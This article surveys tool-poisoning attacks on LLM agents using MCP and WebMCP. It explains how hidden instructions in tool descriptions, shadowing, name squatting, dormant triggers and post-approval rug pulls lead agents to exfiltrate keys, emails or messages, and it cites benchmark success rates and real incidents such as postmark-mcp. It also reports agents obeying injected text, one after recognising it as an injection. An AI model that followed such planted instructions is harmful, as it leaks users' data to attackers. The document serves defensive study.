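# Tool-Poisoning Attacks on LLM Agents: Threat Models, Timing and Detection

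## How an agent gets its tools and what an attacker can change

An LLM agent combines a large language model (LLM) with software that turns some of the model's text into actions. This lets it work through a task in several steps, such as looking up an invoice, writing a covering note and sending both to a customer. The agent acts through tools, which are functions that a program offers to the model along with a written description of what each one does. Often neither the user nor the agent's developer wrote the function or its description.

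Tool poisoning, in the narrow sense, means hiding instructions to the model in a tool's description. In a wider sense, it covers any malicious change to an agent's tools. The wider sense is more useful because an attacker who cannot change the description may still be able to replace the code the tool runs.

Agents usually get outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. In *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 threats to the protocol, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) call it the de facto standard for connecting agents to tools. When the protocol's maintainers announced the current revision, they reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

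### The path of a tool into the agent

MCP has three roles. The host is the application the user interacts with, such as a chat program or a code editor. A server is a program that offers tools, either on the user's machine or over the network. A client is the part of the host that manages the connection to one server.

The server provides a tool definition. According to the Model Context Protocol specification's page *Tools* (2026), a definition contains a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which is a formal list of the arguments the tool accepts. It may also contain a display title, icons, an output schema, and annotations, which are hints about behaviour (that the tool only reads data, for example). The specification's own example is a tool named `get_weather` with a one-line description and a single required argument, the location, which has its own short description.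 An agent's tool list is the set of definitions it can see at a given moment.

A tool then goes from server to use in six steps:

1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request.
2. The server replies with its definitions and a number of milliseconds for which the client may treat the reply as fresh.
3. The host places the definitions in the model's context, the text that the model works from when it produces its next output.
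4. The model picks a tool and writes the arguments.
5. The client sends the server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and those arguments.
6. The server runs its code and returns a result, which the client passes into the model's context.

The model chooses a tool by reading its description. Shen and colleagues stress that this description is free text that the protocol does not validate, and that the input schema has room for more free text in the descriptions of individual arguments. The client receives definitions and results, but not the server's code. The call in step 5 identifies the tool by name, and nothing ties it to the wording the model read in step 3.

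A server may change its tool list at any time. If it has declared that it announces changes, it should send `notifications/tools/list_changed` to every client that has opened a stream for such notices. The notification contains no details, so the client has to send `tools/list` again to see what changed. This is convenient when the server is honest, but it is a weak safeguard against a dishonest one because the same server changes the list and sends the notice. Clients also differ in how they respond. In a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, one contributor counted two clients that failed to fetch the list again.

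The freshness period adds a delay, because the client may go on using its stored copy of the list until the period ends or a change notice arrives. The period is five minutes in the example on the caching page of the Model Context Protocol (2026). The documentation of the official Python kit, Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, gives a default of zero and says clients may ignore the hint. Two agents connected to the same server can therefore be working from different versions of its list.

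The current revision, dated 28 July 2026, removes protocol-level sessions, according to its change log (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now stands alone, and a server may no longer vary its tool list from one connection to the next, though it may still vary the list with the caller's access rights. This restriction is useful, but a client sees only its own copy of the list and cannot check that other clients received the same one. Agents still have sessions in the ordinary sense of one continuous run from loading the tool list to finishing or abandoning the task.

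Admission is the point on this path when a user, a client or a registry (a public catalogue of servers) first accepts the tool as usable. The protocol has no message for it. The specification recommends that applications show which tools the model can see and ask before operations go ahead, but the application decides how. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* cites the specification's statement that the protocol cannot enforce consent or tool safety.

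### Tools that a web page registers

WebMCP moves the server into the browser. A script on a web page registers functions as tools, and an agent can call them instead of searching the page for buttons and form fields. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* is a draft, not a W3C standard, and Chrome (2026) offers the feature as a public trial from version 149.

The page's script calls `registerTool` with a name, a description, an input schema and the function to run. The browser keeps a table that maps each name to one definition and one function, and it rejects a registration if the name is already in the table. A script can later withdraw a tool using a cancellation signal it supplied at registration. *Imperative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026) describes a `toolchange` event that pages can listen for to detect changes, much like the MCP notification.

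Two differences from MCP matter for security. First, an agent learns of a page's tools only by visiting the page, so there may be no separate admission step. Second, a typical page runs scripts from several parties, such as advertising networks and analytics firms, alongside the site's own. The browser records the web origin of each tool, but a script loaded directly into a page runs with that page's origin, so the record does not distinguish the shop's checkout tool from one registered by an advertising script. Protecting tools from third-party scripts was on the agenda at the group's April meeting, according to the minutes (W3C, 2026).

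### Definition, link and behaviour

An attacker can alter the definition, the link between a name and its implementation, or the behaviour behind a definition that stays the same.

An attacker who changes a tool's definition influences the model through the text it reads. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much each field of the definition affects whether a model calls the tool. They offered three models a malicious logging tool, changed one field at a time, and counted the runs in which the model called it. On average, an instruction in the description led to calls in 93% of runs, and a read-only annotation in 87%. Text planted in the input schema averaged 33%, because Gemini 2.5 Flash called the tool but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

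The 87% probably overstates the effect of an annotation by itself. The tool in those runs was named `audit_logger`, which suggests a routine office step, whereas the neutral baseline, which no model called, was named `diagnostic_probe`. When Lee and colleagues relied on the annotation in a separate trial, with a differently named tool and across four tasks, the average was 6%. So the name also affects whether models call a tool, and a single percentage doesn't show how the fields interact. The MCP specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but it has no equivalent warning for descriptions, which the model needs to choose a tool.

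The model writes a tool's name, and software decides which function that name stands for. In MCP, a name should be unique within one server, but two servers may each offer a tool named `search`. The specification advises hosts to tell them apart, for instance with a prefix, and warns against using the server's self-declared name because two servers can share that as well. In WebMCP, whoever registers a name first holds it. An attacker who takes over a name does not need to persuade the model of anything, because the data goes to the attacker's tool even when the model chooses sensibly. Name squatting means offering a malicious tool under the name or with the description of a legitimate one. It exploits either the software's reliance on names or the user's difficulty in telling two servers apart.

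Lee and colleagues make a similar distinction between "hijacking", which changes the set of tools the agent sees, and "framing", which changes how the agent understands them. An attack in which a tool's publisher changes only the code, keeping the name and definition, fits less easily into their scheme. For example, an email tool can keep sending email as described while also copying each message to a stranger, with every field in the tool list unchanged. If the definition includes an output schema, the client can check the form of the result, but this doesn't show what else the server did. With WebMCP, the agent can't see the code either, because the browser's record contains only the tool's name, description, schema, annotations and origin.

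### Poisoned tools and poisoned content

Agents also encounter hostile instructions in what their tools return, such as a web page, a customer review or a file. Chrome's security guidance for agent developers (2026) distinguishes "malicious manifests", where the instructions are in the tool definition, from "contaminated outputs", where an otherwise trustworthy tool returns someone else's text containing them. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, a set of Microsoft slides (Huang, 2025), makes the same distinction. Both routes work because a model processes instructions and data as one sequence of text.

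Tool definitions and the content that tools return differ in who writes them and when they reach the agent. To poison a definition, an attacker must control the tool or the place where the agent looks for it, whereas to poison content, an attacker only needs to post a comment that the agent will later read. A definition enters the context before any call and can influence the agent even if it never uses that tool, while content arrives only after a call returns. A definition is also fairly stable, so someone can inspect it once and keep a copy, but content changes on every call by design.

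Shen and colleagues recount an incident that shows the difference. In early 2025, attackers placed malicious files in public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When a developer's assistant read such a file through its GitHub tool, the text steered the assistant into using another tool to send out data from private repositories. This was an attack through content, because the GitHub tool worked as intended and nobody had altered its definition, name or code. If the tool's publisher had made it insert those instructions into its results, the model might have received identical text, but the attack would have been tool poisoning in the wider sense, because the tool's behaviour would have changed.

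### What a threat model has to state

A threat model describes what an attacker can do and wants to do. For attacks on tools, it must include the attacker's position, what the attacker can change from there, the attacker's goal, and two points in time.

What else an attacker can change depends largely on their position. A server's publisher, or someone who has stolen the publisher's credentials, can change both a tool's definition and its behaviour. The owner of a second server connected to the same host cannot edit the first server's tools, but can offer a tool with the same name as one of them or write a description that refers to them. Lee and colleagues assume the attack comes from a compromised third-party script, such as an advertising kit that the victim's site loads. An attacker could also use a browser extension. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome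 Warns* quotes Chrome's guidance that extensions with the right permissions can run their own code on a page even without WebMCP.

Lee and colleagues give their attacker three goals: to make the agent call the malicious tool instead of the proper one, to make it pass along sensitive data in the arguments, and to change the order of steps while the task still appears to finish normally. A study that counts only wrong tool calls will miss some attacks that achieve the other two goals. Attack success rates, the share of test runs in which an attack reaches its stated goal, are therefore comparable only between studies that set the same goal.

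The compromise time is when a tool's definition or implementation becomes malicious. The activation time is when the compromised tool first affects what the agent does. Caching alone can separate the two. Suppose a client fetches a tool list at 9:00 and caches it for five minutes, and the server's owner changes both the description and the code at 9:01 without sending a notice. The new code can act on the next call, perhaps at 9:02, while the model still receives the old description until the client fetches the list again. The gap may be months for a dormant tool, which is malicious from the start but behaves normally until some condition holds. It may be seconds if someone replaces a tool during a session, though Lee and colleagues found that a replacement can also come too late to have any effect. The distinction matters for detection because a stored record of the tool is a sound basis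 for comparison only if it dates from before the compromise.

### One email tool from publication to use

In an invented example, a small company publishes an MCP server on 1 March with a tool called `send_mail`, which takes a recipient, subject and body as arguments. A registry lists the server the same day. On 10 March Dana, a bookkeeper at a wholesaler, connects the server to her assistant. The client fetches the server's tool list and shows her the definition of `send_mail`, which she approves. In April the company adds an optional argument for copying in other recipients. This is a harmless example of drift, which is any change in a tool's definition or behaviour over time.

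On 2 June at 9:00, Dana asks the assistant to send a customer his invoice. The client loads the tool list. At 9:02 the model picks `send_mail`, and the client sends the call. An attacker could interfere at several points in this sequence.

| Compromise time | What the attacker does | What changes | Activation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Publishes the tool with instructions to the model in its description | Definition | When the model first reads the list, on or after 10 March |
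| 1 March | Publishes a dormant tool that waits for a certain date or recipient | Behaviour, once the condition holds | The first call that meets the condition |
| Before 10 March | Lists another server with the same tool name and description (name squatting) | Link between name and implementation | The first call, if Dana connects the wrong server |
| 10 March to 2 June | Rewrites the description that Dana approved (a rug pull, meaning a malicious change after approval) | Definition | When the model first reads the new list |
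| 10 March to 2 June | Makes the server copy each message to an outside address (also a rug pull) | Behaviour | The next call |
| 2 June, 9:00 to 9:02 | Puts another implementation behind `send_mail` while the assistant is working | Link between name and implementation | The 9:02 call, if the replacement comes first |

When Dana gave her approval on 10 March, she could have caught the poisoned description if her client displayed all of it. She could not have caught the dormant tool, because its definition was accurate but incomplete and she never saw its code. The changes of April, May and June had not yet happened.

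Suppose instead that the customer replies to the invoice and includes an instruction for the assistant to forward the whole ledger. The assistant opens the reply with a legitimate mail-reading tool and may well follow the instruction. Dana could lose as much as in any row of the table, but nobody has tampered with her tools. Comparing them with their earlier versions would show only the harmless argument that the company added in April.

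## Tools that are malicious from the first listing

In the first rows of Dana's timeline, somebody publishes an already malicious mail tool on 1 March. The tool was compromised before admission, so no clean version has ever reached the registry, Dana or her client. If her client saves a copy of the definition on 10 March, it saves the attacker's text. Unless the attacker edits that text, every later comparison will match.

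The attacker only has to get the tool listed and wait for someone to install it. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, collected 67,057 servers from six public registries. They call the registries "honest-but-flawed" because the operators mean no harm but don't vet the descriptions that developers submit. When they screened the servers from four of the registries, they found 18 with suspicious or vulnerable tool descriptions and 833 with exploitable coding flaws. The count of 18 is small, but it depends on what their screening program can detect.

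### The first demonstration

The term "tool poisoning" comes from *MCP Security Notification*, which the security company Invariant Labs published on 1 April 2025. The company used the term in its narrow sense.

Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack with a tool that added two numbers but also accepted a free-text note as a third argument. The tool's description included instructions for the model to read two private files on the user's computer, copy their contents into the note, and keep the user occupied with an explanation of arithmetic. One file held credentials for other MCP servers, and the other was a key for logging in to remote machines. When Invariant Labs connected the tool to the code editor Cursor, the agent followed the instructions. Cursor's dialog box for approving the call hid most of the arguments, so the user saw a request to add two numbers.

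The attack relies on the difference between what the model reads and what the user sees. Li and Gao surveyed four popular hosts, including Cursor and Claude Desktop, and found two display styles. The simple style shows a server's name, its connection status and a switch, while the complete style also lists each tool with its description and arguments. Hosts require the user to confirm each call by default, but they also offer a mode that runs tools automatically, in which the user may not see even a shortened version of the call.

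### How a tool does harm without being called

In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server with an email tool and a malicious server with another adding tool. The adding tool's description contained an invented technical rule that the email tool had to send all messages to the attacker's address. When the user asked the agent to email a named person, the agent sent the message to that address instead. The task involved no addition, and the agent did not need to call the malicious tool. Invariant Labs called this "shadowing".

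A malicious tool's description can affect how the model uses other tools because the model reads the definitions from all connected servers as one text. A rule about the email tool has the same effect whether it appears in that tool's own description or in an unrelated tool's. When the model later writes the arguments for an email, it may apply the rule.

The harmful call then goes through a tool that the user trusts and that already has permission to send mail, so restricting the new tool's permissions doesn't stop the attack. Inspecting the new tool's code doesn't reveal it either, because the code can be a harmless addition function. The session log lists only calls to trusted tools, and the only sign of the attack is an unfamiliar address among the arguments.

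### The first large measurement

Invariant Labs showed that the attack could work but gave no success rates. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) published the first large set of test cases, *MCPTox*, in August. They used language models to draft poisoned tools for 45 real MCP servers, which had 353 tools in total, and then checked the drafts by hand. They report 1,312 test cases, though their counts by type add up to 1,497.

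Each case paired a harmless user request with one poisoned tool. The researchers put the poisoned definition in the agent's instructions alongside the server's real tools and recorded which tool call the agent wrote. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent used one of the real tools to carry out the hidden instruction.

The cases followed three patterns. In the first, the user asked for something the poisoned tool claimed to do, such as telling the time, and the description included an instruction to read an unrelated file first. This succeeded in 36.7% of cases on average. In the second, the description presented the poisoned tool as a background check that had to run alongside another operation, which succeeded in 26.7%. In the third, the description altered an argument of a legitimate call, as in the redirected email, which succeeded in 46.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest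 that this pattern is the hardest for agents to notice because the agent still calls the tool the user wanted, with only one argument changed.

The researchers tested 16 models, running four of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 20 agents. The average attack success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Agents almost never refused, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in under 3% of cases. More capable models were often easier to attack, which the researchers attribute to those models following instructions better. For the four Qwen3 models, the average success rate was 15% without reasoning and 44.5% with it.

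These figures describe what a model tried to do in a single turn, because the test ended once the model wrote a tool call. They also leave out the 18.9% of failed attacks in which the agent called the poisoned tool itself. The researchers counted these as failures because the attack was no longer stealthy, but a user would probably still consider running a stranger's code a bad outcome.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether an instruction that works in a tool's result works in a tool's description. They moved the malicious instructions from InjecAgent, an older benchmark of attacks through results, into descriptions. Against Qwen3-8b with reasoning on, these succeeded in 0.1% of cases, compared with 41.8% for instructions written for descriptions. Their explanation is that a result is the last thing the model has read and seems to call for a response, whereas a description is one of many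 standing entries. An instruction in a description therefore has to specify when it applies, which is why the successful ones read like rules, with a condition, an action and a plausible reason. A defence tested only against poisoned results may do much worse or much better against poisoned descriptions.

### What newer models do

The models in *MCPTox* are now old. The broadest measurement of current ones is in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026). In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested whether agent frameworks, the software libraries that connect the protocol to the model (such as LangChain or Pydantic AI), add any protection. They tested eleven frameworks, plus a direct connection to OpenAI's interface as a baseline, with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, for a total of 9,720 combinations.

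The researchers connected each agent to a legitimate server, which offered tools for handling files and making web requests, and a malicious server, which offered the poisoned tool. They planted a secret in the agent's working folder and ran a separate web server that logged any attempt to contact it. Unlike *MCPTox*, their test executed the agent's tool calls.

The attack succeeded in 2,113 (22.9%) of the 9,215 combinations that produced a verdict. Shaikh and Montaruli read the frameworks' code and found that none checks tool descriptions, but two block some attacks by accident, so the pooled rate is slightly lower than it would be without framework defences. Pydantic AI does not load two tools with the same name, which kept its rate down to 16.6%. AG2 rarely completes the outgoing call specified in a poisoned description, and its rate was 4.6%. Excluding these two frameworks raises the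 pooled rate to 25.5%.

The way the test handled duplicate tool names also raises the figure. In fourteen of the scenarios, the malicious tool had the same name as a legitimate one. Five of the frameworks would have failed or dropped one of the two definitions, so the researchers merged the lists themselves and kept the malicious version. Some of the successes in those frameworks therefore depend on the malicious version being kept, which might not happen in a real installation.

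The study also counts outcomes of very different severity as "successes". The planted secret reached the logging server in 255 combinations, or 2.8% of those with a verdict. In another 487, the agent contacted the logging server without sending the secret. In the remaining 1,371, the agent made a malicious call but nothing reached the logging server, mostly because of how the researchers built the test. In 1,067 of these, the agent called a tool on the malicious server that only recorded the call and returned a dummy reply, whereas a real attacker would have received whatever the arguments contained. In 290 others, the agent only read a planted file.

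The 45 scenarios also include attacks through tool results and other routes. In the 26 that used the description, the success rate was 27.2%.

Differences between models were much larger than differences between most frameworks:

| Model | Attack success rate in Shaikh and Montaruli |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
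| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Better models are no longer consistently easier to attack. Anthropic's newer models did far better than its older ones, while Mistral Large 3 did twice as badly as its predecessor. Refusals are no longer rare either. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of its 530 combinations, citing the poisoned description. But in four of the ten cases where Claude Sonnet 5 failed, it identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the call anyway.

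The low rates may overstate the models' resistance for two reasons. Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that, because the scenarios come from published techniques, a model may have been trained on similar attacks and could do worse against a new one. The study also did not measure how well each model completes ordinary tasks, so a model that uses tools badly could look resistant. This may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.6% here and 70.9% in *MCPTox*, but the two tests differ in so many ways that the cause is hard to identify.

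In *COPEX*, Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026) ran each attack 15 times on each of nine models, using the same agent software throughout, which makes it easier to compare one type of attack with another. One type, which they call parameter poisoning, uses a tool description to change the user's arguments, much like the redirected email that Invariant Labs described in April 2025. It succeeded in 43% of runs on average. It never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, but it did in two-thirds of attempts against GPT-5.5 and in every attempt against Gemini 3.1.

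Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of the MCP development kit replied that the host should review tool calls. LangChain said its library should pass on the server's content unchanged. Microsoft pointed out that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, gave a similar answer but promised to make its documentation clearer. Each position is defensible for a single supplier, but together they leave the decision about a new tool to whoever installs it, and that person may never see the tool's full description.

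### Name squatting

Name squatting needs no hidden instruction, because the malicious tool's description can be an exact copy of the legitimate one.

Attacks through a registry target the user. Shen and colleagues describe registries that accept a server without checking who is registering it, so anyone can list one named "github-mcp-server". They also describe a registry that checks the identity of remote servers but exempts any server marked as local, so an attacker can avoid the check by marking a server as local. *Securing GenAI Multi-Agent Systems Against Tool Squatting* (2025), an early paper on the problem, adds that an insider, such as an administrator, could register a fake tool in a company's own catalogue, which a check on outsiders would miss.

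Inside the host, squatting targets the software that matches names to tools. Pydantic AI refuses to load duplicate names, which stopped 250 of the combinations in Shaikh and Montaruli's study before the model received anything. But that rule catches only exact duplicates, so a name with one extra word would pass. On a WebMCP page, the first script to register a name keeps it, so a squatter has to register the name before the legitimate script does.

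Choosing a better model seems to offer little protection against look-alike servers and tools. In the tests by Birhan and colleagues, a look-alike server succeeded in 94.8% of runs. It succeeded every time against Claude Opus 4.7, which had the lowest average attack success rate across all the attacks in the study. A look-alike tool succeeded in 58.5% of runs, and eight of the nine models had a rate of exactly 60%, as one would expect if three of the five scenarios worked on almost any model and two on none. A model can judge a tool only by its name and description, and an attacker can copy both. To tell the original from the copy, the host needs something the attacker cannot copy, such as a verified publisher identity.

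The same study reports a success rate of only 0.7% for "tool shadowing", in which a malicious server registers tools that overlap with legitimate ones. This doesn't contradict Invariant Labs, which used the term for a description that changes how the agent uses another server's tool.

### Dormant tools

The attacks described so far activate soon after admission, when the agent first reads the tool list or first calls the tool. In *MalTool* (2026), for example, researchers inserted harmful code into working tools so that it ran on every call while the tool still did its job. Someone who ran such a tool in a sandbox and watched its network traffic would have a fair chance of noticing the attack.

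A dormant tool avoids this by misbehaving only when a condition is met, so a trial that doesn't meet the condition will show nothing wrong. The condition may be in the server's code, as with a mail tool that copies messages only after a certain date. In the benchmark *Trust No Tool* (2026), tools behave almost normally until the final call meets a hidden condition.

The condition may also be in the tool's description, and then the model has to recognise when it holds. *SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this form. The attacker publishes a tool with a plausible use, such as repairing garbled text or resolving contradictions between sources. The agent has no reason to call the tool until it encounters garbled or contradictory text. The attacker wants the agent to choose the malicious tool whenever that happens, however late in the task.

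The attacker in this threat model has no access to the victim's agent and does not know which model it uses or what the user will ask. The attacker knows the general type of task and the tools usually used for it, and can use a different model to prepare the attack. In one version, the attacker also plants garbled text on a page or in a document that the agent's legitimate tools are likely to retrieve. The other version needs no planted text, because disagreement between sources triggers the tool.

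Zhou and colleagues call an attack ε-persistent if, in every round t in which the condition holds,

P(the agent calls the malicious tool in round t | everything in its context at round t) ≥ ε.

A round is one cycle of choosing a tool, calling it and reading the result. The inequality has to hold in every round, so ε is determined by the round in which the attack works least well. For example, an attack that always works in round 2 and never in round 15 has an ε of zero.

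By this measure, plain tool poisoning did badly. The researchers gave agents a 20-round task, made the condition true in one round at a time, and repeated each test 20 times. The small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, failed from the start to call the malicious tool. The larger Qwen-2.5-72B called it in some early rounds but hardly ever later. This is probably because the model stops mentioning the condition in its reasoning as the context gets longer. When the researchers began the smaller model's reasoning with a short phrase about the garbled text, it called the tool about 90% of the time or more in every round.

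SEAL is a method for producing that effect from outside, using attacker text chosen to make the model bring up the condition unprompted. The researchers tested it on seven other tasks of six to ten rounds each, running each task once for every round in which the condition could first appear. With planted text, Qwen-2.5-7B called the malicious tool in 75% of runs, ranging from 33% to 100% across tasks. Their figures for plain poisoning on the same tasks work out to about 8%.

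The 75% figure comes from a small sample, 39 of 52 runs, with five to nine runs per task. The contrast with plain poisoning also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B called the malicious tool in about 73% of runs under plain poisoning and about 90% under SEAL, so plain poisoning was already dangerous for that model. Zhou and colleagues report that text prepared on these small models also worked on much stronger ones, including GPT-5.5. They measured whether the agent called the tool, but not what an attacker could have gained from the call.

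The kind of condition can also affect how often an attack succeeds. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) examines dormant instructions planted by an attacker outside tool definitions. Instructions set to activate on a particular tool call in a later request succeeded in 12% of cases on two Qwen3.5 models. Those set to activate on a cue about time succeeded in 88% of cases on one model and 82% on the other.

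A person reading a SEAL description on the day it was published would see an offer to repair garbled text when it appears, as a legitimate repair tool might offer. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o check the descriptions for malicious content, it flagged none of the SEAL tools, although it caught all the cruder injections they tried.

### Why a dormant tool looks like a mid-session hijack

Suppose Dana's assistant has called `send_mail` forty times since March, and each message has gone only to its intended recipient. At 9:02 on 2 June, the tool sends an invoice to the customer and also copies it to an outside address. Someone monitoring the traffic could explain this in two ways. The server's code may have contained a condition since 1 March, for instance to copy any invoice above £10,000, and this was the first invoice to meet it. Or the tool may have been harmless until 9:01, when an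 attacker replaced its implementation and kept its name.

In both cases, the monitor records forty ordinary calls and one bad one, all to a tool with the same name and description. The definition also matches a stored copy, because neither attacker edited the text. The dormant tool was the same at 9:02 as before, and only the amount on the invoice had changed.

The server's code would show whether the tool was malicious from the start or replaced later, but Dana's client never receives it. She could resend an old, smaller invoice and see whether the tool copies it. If it does, somebody has probably replaced the implementation. If it doesn't, the tool may have been dormant from the start, but a replacement that copies only certain invoices could produce the same result.

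A tool of the SEAL type produces a similar pattern in the agent's log. After several rounds of ordinary searches, the agent suddenly calls a repair tool that it has never used and that the user did not ask for. It looks as if someone has just added the tool or rewritten its description. Comparing the current tool list with a stored copy helps somewhat, because a match rules out both explanations and leads the investigator back to the original wording. The text that triggered the call may be just a garbled string containing no instruction, so searching the retrieved pages for hostile commands could find nothing.

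Mistaking one kind of attack for the other leads to the wrong repair. If Dana's company concludes that the compromise happened at 9:01, it will restore the previous day's version of the server and treat the forty earlier calls as a record of the tool's behavior before it was compromised. But if the tool was malicious and dormant from the start, the restored version contains the same trigger condition, and the attacker's code handled all forty calls.

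## Tools that are changed after they have been approved

When Dana approved `send_mail` on 10 March, its definition accurately described what its code did. After a rug pull, her approval no longer applies to the tool she is using.

Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use. A program checks something and later acts on the result as if nothing had changed. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026) applies the idea to MCP. The check is the approval at time t₁, and the use happens at any later time t₂ when the model reads the definition or the server runs the code. The approval justifies the use only if the tool is the same at t₂ as it was at t₁. For Dana's invoice, t₂ is twelve weeks after t₁.

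A client could check the tool again at t₂, but it would need a record of exactly what the user approved, which MCP does not require. Shen and colleagues note that the protocol does not require checks of a server's identity or content, so trust depends entirely on the server's web address or its location on the user's disk. An attacker who changes the tool but keeps the same address or location therefore changes nothing the client relies on.

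### Five routes to a changed tool

| Route | What the attacker changes | What the client can observe | What prompts a new approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten description | The text in the server's tool list | The new text, once it fetches the list again | Nothing in the protocol |
| New package release | The code of a server on the user's machine | New files and perhaps a new version number, often with the same definition | Nothing in the protocol, though the user may have to install the update |
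| Changed dependency | A library that the server's code uses | New library files, with the server's own version unchanged | Usually nothing |
| Change on a remote host | The code on the operator's machine | Only the results of calls | Nothing |
| Redirected endpoint | The machine behind an address, or the client's own record of the address or launch command | Possibly nothing in the first case, and an edited configuration file in the second | Nothing in the first case, and in the second a prompt from some clients |

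A rewritten description is the easiest change for the client to detect, because the client receives the whole text. It can miss the change only if it does not compare that text with the earlier version. With the other routes, the definition can stay the same word for word, and the evidence is either in files that an MCP client is not required to inspect or on a machine it cannot access.

Users can protect themselves from such changes more easily when a tool runs locally. *Why MCP security is different* notes that a remote operator controls every reply to `tools/list` and can change the descriptions at any time, or on a timer, without any action by the victim. A local server comes as a package, so a new version has to reach the user's machine before it can do harm, which gives the user a chance to inspect it. A user who pins the exact versions of the package and all its dependencies can keep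 running the same code indefinitely. Many users don't do this, and if the command that starts the server names a package without a version, the package manager may fetch a newer release at launch without asking.

Keeping a local program's files unchanged also has limits, because the program can download instructions or data while it runs, or contain a switch that changes its behaviour later. A malicious local program is also harder to repair, since each copy keeps running until its owner uninstalls it, whereas a remote operator can remove malicious code for every user with one change. Even the remote repair may take time to reach everyone. Under the current revision of the Model Context Protocol, a server can mark its tool list as public, which allows shared intermediaries to store it, so a client could receive the poisoned list from one of them after the server has returned to the clean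 one.

### The WhatsApp demonstration

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (7 April 2025) describes an agent connected to a trusted server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages and to an attacker's server, which offered a tool that returned a fact of the day.

When the attacker's server first started, its tool had an accurate one-line description, and the user approved it. From the second launch onwards, the server returned a different description for the same tool. The new description contained instructions to send WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and to include the user's earlier messages. As in the company's redirected-email experiment, the agent sent the messages through the trusted server and never had to call the attacker's tool.

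Invariant Labs observed that some clients showed a tool's description at installation but did not tell users when it later changed. The user's last safeguard was the dialog box that asked them to confirm each WhatsApp message. It showed an unfamiliar phone number instead of the intended recipient's, but the stolen messages were outside the visible part of the text field. A careful user could have noticed the wrong number and refused, but would have had no hint that another tool had changed.

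This attack is partly a rug pull and partly a dormant tool, because the definition became malicious after approval but the program that served it had contained the switch from the start. A defender who had saved the definition on the first day would see the change at the second launch, but a saved fingerprint of the program's files would not reveal it, because the files did not have to change. Invariant Labs adds that an attacker could limit the switch to a short period or to certain users, so another user who fetched the same tool list for comparison might receive the harmless version.

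### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025, the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The server, `postmark-mcp`, let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial mail service. Its publisher had copied code from Postmark's public repository and released it under the same name on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Postmark said it had no connection with the package and had not previously published its server on npm.

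The package was therefore a case of name squatting from its first day, but it worked as described for a while. Then the publisher added a line of code that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an outside address.

Koi counts 15 clean versions but numbers them 1.0.0 to 1.0.15, which makes 16 if the publisher skipped none. Postmark also refers to 15. The sources agree that 1.0.15 was the last clean version. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version, and Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) describes 1.0.15 as benign.

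The postmark-mcp package was clean for only about two days, far less than the months that Koi warns a tool can stay legitimate. Snyk's timeline puts the first release on 15 September and version 1.0.18 on 17 September, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) also dates 1.0.16 to 17 September. Because the fifteen or sixteen clean releases came so close together, their number is very weak evidence of how far anyone had tested the package. The timing also means that users were attacked in two different ways. Anyone who installed the package on 16 September and updated on the 18th suffered a rug pull, while anyone who first installed it on the 18th approved a tool that was already malicious.

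Koi acknowledges that its estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day is a guess. It assumes that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and that each of those was an organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. Downloads are a poor count of organisations, since one organisation can download a package many times, and this package was gone from npm by 25 September, ten days after its first release.

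Snyk reprinted the code of version 1.0.18, which shows that an MCP client had little chance of noticing the blind copy. The email tool's definition had no argument for one, and the server added the outside address only after the call arrived, so a user who checked every argument before approving the call would not have seen it. The result reported success and gave the message's identifier, recipient and subject. The server also reported its own version as 1.0.0, because the publisher had hard-coded that number and never updated it. The current specification recommends that servers identify themselves with every result, but a client that relied on this to detect new releases would have missed all of them.

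The added address was the only notable difference Snyk found between the code of versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18, so comparing tool definitions would have revealed nothing. Detecting the change required comparing the code of successive releases, watching where the mail went, or comparing the tool's behaviour with its earlier behaviour, as the detection method TrustShiftProbe does. Koi says its software flagged the package because 1.0.16 behaved differently from earlier versions.

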